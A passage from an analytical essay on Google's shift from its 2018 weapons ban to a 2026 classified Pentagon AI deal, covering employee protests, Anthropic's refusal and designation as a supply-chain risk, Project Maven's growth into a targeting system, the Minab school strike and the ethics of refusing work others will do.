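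This is an argument for working with democratic governments, which Google had never ruled out. It does not explain why a company that wants democracies to lead must also be free to build weapons for them. Democracies might lose to authoritarian states without AI weapons, which would make a blanket refusal by the best laboratories dangerous. Even then, Google could have replaced the ban with a list of permitted weapons, such as missile defence.

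Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026, describes what remained as a judgement that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. The 2018 document already contained a similar test for technologies that posed a material risk of harm, but its weapons ban applied whatever the benefits. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner recalls Hassabis telling staff that the principles had not changed, and objects that a principle is something a company commits to in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. Turner is right about the text, because deleting a prohibition changes what a company has promised even if its values stay the same.

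At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a vice president, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work. TechSpot reported that Hassabis was comfortable with this and spoke of helping elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### Anthropic's refusal and Google's agreement

By then the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. A memo of 9 January gave contractors 180 days to agree, according to Turner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked with the military under a contract that excluded lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon gave it a few days to drop these limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary,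 at first claimed that contractors had to stop using Claude even outside their military work, but later backed down. Anthropic sued, and a judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Google signed its deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reported that the agreement amended an existing $200 million contract and let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

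The agreement states that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, the two uses Anthropic had refused, unless people keep appropriate oversight and control. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", eWeek reported, and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Legal experts told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that the wording on surveillance and weapons imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The word "lawful" also does little to limit surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI model combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life.

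Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google appears to have got weaker terms than OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that undisclosed parts of OpenAI's contract might undo the guarantee.

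In a statement carried in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. But in February it had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google could refuse that project because it knew what the product was for. On a classified network, it may never learn what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini, so it cannot review each use.

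One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried about the precedent for later models. But a model doesn't have to run on a drone to help with an attack. Staff could use it to sort intelligence and suggest targets for a person to approve, and the agreement leaves them free to. Maven was much more limited. In 2017 Google had agreed to detect certain objects in unclassified video.

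### The protest of 2026

The Next Web reported that more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed the letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, which Google would be unable to monitor. The number of signers had passed 600 by the time of the deal and reached about 1,000 in early May.

Turner had been campaigning inside the company since February. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 employees signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. In March Dean backed Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave over Google's own deal.

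Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have made Google's limits harder to abandon. It included binding contract language and a plan for a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division. The body could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days, but Google would have had to disclose any decision to overrule it in a yearly report to its AI staff. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and Turner never received an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, in which case Google could have walked away. This account comes from a disappointed campaigner, and others may have objected in private without his knowledge.

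Few people resigned over the agreement. Turner left, and when he published his essay in July he knew of only one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who had worked on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she could not help build technology that made it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". Dean left in August. Turner thinks Dean honoured the pledge by leaving, but acknowledges there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

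### Why the employees had less leverage

By mid-May 2018, about 4.7 percent of the staff had signed the letter. The 1,000 signatures of 2026 would be 1.2 percent of that workforce, and the true share is lower because Alphabet has grown since. The comparison is slightly unfair to the later protest, because the 2018 letter had circulated for weeks before it reached 4,000 signatures, but the difference is far too large for timing alone to explain.

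Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, gave Fortune two main explanations. Layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had weakened employees' bargaining position, and Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they used to organise. There is good evidence for the second explanation. News of Maven spread on an internal mailing list in 2018. In 2026 Google never announced the Gemini agreement to its staff, and the DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not even heard of the letter. Turner learned of the signing late at night from a group on the private messaging app Signal. He could still post in a DeepMind discussion channel but believed Google disapproved of organising there, so he wrote privately to people who had reacted to his messages with a heart.

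The evidence for the effect of layoffs is weaker. Fear of losing one's job is a plausible reason not to sign a letter, but no one has asked the people who didn't sign. Some may have approved of the deal. By 2026, Google had been selling cloud services to the Pentagon for years, and people strongly opposed to such work had had plenty of time to leave.

We can't tell from either explanation whether Google would have given way to a larger protest. In 2018 the company could end its involvement by letting a small contract run out, but in 2026 the employees had to stop it from signing a new one while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were accepting similar terms. Refusing was also riskier, because the Pentagon had just shown that it might label a company that refused a "supply chain risk." Google sells to many federal agencies and to businesses that work for them, so the label could have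 cost it much more than the contract was worth.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation, though. Google deleted its weapons clause a year before the ultimatum, and Lue described its growing interest in national security work a month before. The threat may have made Google sign sooner, but it was already moving in that direction. The threat also does not explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which was also dealing with the Pentagon.

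The earlier protest may even have hurt Google's position in the negotiations. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after its employees objected. Their worry that the company might back out again grew when Dean and other Google researchers signed the brief for Anthropic.

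## Who took over the work, and whether Google's exit mattered

### What happened to Google's part of Maven

Project Maven involved three separate jobs: maintaining the detection algorithms, supplying computing power, and building the screen on which soldiers see the results. Not all of them went to Palantir, a data-analysis company, though many accounts run the three together and describe Palantir as having taken over Google's contract.

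After Google's contract ended in 2019, a startup called Xnor.ai kept Google's algorithms in use for Maven, Katrina Manson told The Wire China, a business magazine. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 and stopped the Maven work.

Google did not leave the project completely. In 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, sent staff an email that The Intercept obtained. He wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on Google Cloud. He said Google would provide only "basic compute service" and none of its AI products, and that its internal ethics review had approved the vendor. The vendor may have been Xnor.ai, since the work and the dates match, but the email is not enough to confirm it.

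Renting out ordinary servers contributes much less to Maven than training a detector on drone footage. But Google's break with the programme was incomplete under the employees' rule against outsourcing responsibility, because another company was using Google's models and Google was still selling computing power to the programme.

Palantir built the map display that Drew Cukor had hoped Google would build. Cukor never got the team he wanted at Google for it, and Google's main work on Maven had been something else. In 2018 he began working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and a few others on a platform that would combine Maven's detections with maps, video and other data. Palantir was reluctant at first because it preferred crunching data to designing displays and doubted that AI would be useful, but its prototype won out and became the Maven Smart System.

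Amazon and Microsoft now supply the algorithms, according to Manson. Amazon also provides the platform's cloud servers. Microsoft was one of the companies Cukor approached at the start, so it was not simply a replacement for Google. Clarifai, a New York startup, trained image-recognition models for Maven, and Anduril, a young defence company, joined in 2018 with equipment and software for collecting and combining sensor data. ECS Federal, the contractor that had hired Google, stayed on to integrate the suppliers' AI. More than fifty companies now contribute to the platform.

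### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven had reached more than 60 military sites by the end of 2018, but most users were still looking at marks on drone video. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the new platform could help with targeting. Maven also began training models on satellite photographs, since satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

The corps put this to use after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At first the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores recovered after the suppliers retrained the models on new satellite images. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Kraus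 reports that the corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year deal to extend the Maven platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion. The ceiling is the most it may spend, so the increase reflects expected demand rather than actual purchases. NATO acquired its own version in the spring of 2025, and by October ten member countries were seeking one for their own forces.

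In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", with its own continuing place in the budget, by the end of September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Such totals can include people who rarely log in. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had about 13,000 accounts but only about 2,500 regular users. Even so, the platform was becoming standard equipment. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

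Much of the growth in 2026 came during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief put the US total at 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The United States could hit far more than that, according to an intelligence official who spoke to Manson. Image recognition had raised its daily capacity from under 100 targets to 1,000, the official said, and adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the fighting was still going on in November.

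One of those language models was Anthropic's Claude, which the military kept using in Iran during its dispute with the company. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. This distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because the corps also used "points of interest" to mean possible targets in Ukraine.

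### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. US officials told several news organisations that American forces were responsible, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

The best-supported explanation is that the strike relied on outdated intelligence. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency's records labelled the school as a military target when the agency passed them to Central Command. Yet satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, a sports field had been marked out and the walls had been painted blue and pink. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency",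 had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

The role of AI is much less clear. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review also blames cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

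Palantir's denial and the Bloomberg report could both be true. If the records listed the school as a military building, Maven could have recommended it while working as designed, and anyone who checked the recommendation only against those records would have found nothing wrong. Careful reviewers therefore look for newer evidence. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence on a possible target are "just the start".

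The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school or only displayed a target that people had already chosen, who approved the strike, how long they spent on it, or whether Claude played any part. The answers would change how much blame the software deserves. The pace of the campaign may have mattered more than any single recommendation, since staff preparing 1,000 strikes in a day have little time to question an old label. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

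### Would others have done the same work?

Minab is the kind of outcome the Google employees feared, and it happened seven years after Google's contract ended. It therefore seems to support a common objection to their protest, that refusing changes nothing because other companies will do the work just as well and just as soon.

After Google's announcement in June 2018, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over its Maven work, current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said that a company refusing to work on Maven affected only which American technologists would build the military's AI, not whether the military would use it. Apple's decision to end Xnor.ai's Maven work shows that a replacement can drop out too. The programme would have suffered if enough capable companies had refused, but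 too few did.

It is less clear that the others could do the work as well and as soon. Lynch himself thought they could not. Without the industry's best people, he said, the Pentagon would pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product, which might lead to mistakes and put soldiers in danger. Robert Work, Maven's founder, made a similar argument in Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon*. He accepted that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot", but said it might also save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians, a number he used only as an illustration.

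If Lynch was right, Google's exit did change something, and the objection fails. The change would not necessarily have been for the worse. A weaker system might make more mistakes, but commanders might also rely on it for fewer strikes.

Maven shows little sign of a lasting loss of quality. Amazon's and Microsoft's engineers are not obviously worse than Google's, and the failure in Ukraine came from a shortage of suitable training images, which Google would also have faced. A modest delay is more plausible, because Google's algorithms lost their maintainers twice in about a year and Cukor had to find someone else to build his display. There is no public comparison of Google's models and their replacements, so any estimate of that delay is a guess.

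Even if other companies could fully replace Google's work, its exit probably helped Palantir, which had far fewer reservations about targeting, become central to the programme. This was a considerable effect, and one the protesters had not wanted. Palantir was on its way out of the Defense Department when it won its first Maven contract, and one member of the team told Manson that the programme "brought Palantir back to life". Cukor pressed the company to build the platform, particularly after Google dropped out.

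### The ten deaths in Kabul

In a LinkedIn post, the Maven team member blamed resistance at Google for ten deaths in the 2021 Kabul drone strike. That accusation rests on the same supposed delay. It is true only if Google's exit held the software back and the software would otherwise have been running on that drone's feed. The software would also have had to mark something the crew missed, early enough to make them stop.

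The video gives the claim some support. The Air Force's inspector general found that it showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss. A good detector might have marked the child.

The link to Google is much weaker. The military was using Maven's software at eight or more sites in Afghanistan by 2018, years before the strike, and used Maven to follow the evacuation from Kabul during which the strike took place. To blame the protest, one would have to show that nobody had connected Maven to this drone because Google left, and the LinkedIn post, as Kraus quotes it, offers no evidence of that.

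### Responsibility when someone else is willing

The employees' central demand was that Google have no part in Maven, which Google could meet even if the project continued. A person can have good reason to refuse a job even if someone else will do it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who looks only at the results will tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do.

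Other firms offered to replace Google. If a supplier stopped being responsible because another could replace it, no supplier would be responsible for Maven, because each could say that another would have done the work.

This reply does not show that working on Maven was wrong or that the consequences were irrelevant. An engineer would have a serious reason to stay if she were confident that her work would prevent mistaken strikes and that her replacement's would not.

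### How the Pentagon responded

Other suppliers could replace Google, but its departure alarmed the Pentagon because officials were worried about the rest of Silicon Valley, where most of the leading AI researchers worked. In an internal memo sent to about 50 defence officials on 28 June 2018, the department admitted that it had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and needed to win over the experts on whom its AI plans depended.

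The department then asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The panel included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the review, said the board was seeking out critics and that the Pentagon had to be willing "to impose some constraints" on itself. But he did not expect the board to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons.

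In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, based on the board's advice, that require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, in part, that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. The principles set standards for how the military builds and uses AI, but unlike Google's 2018 rules, they did not rule out weapons.

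The Trump administration had been discussing how to make clearer to the military's weapons engineers that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomy. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the dispute over Maven stopped that discussion "at least temporarily" while the department's leaders sought the board's support.

Maven became exempt from freedom-of-information requests not long after the controversy, and its budget is now classified. The timing does not prove that the protest caused this secrecy, since the military might have hidden the programme anyway as it moved into targeting.
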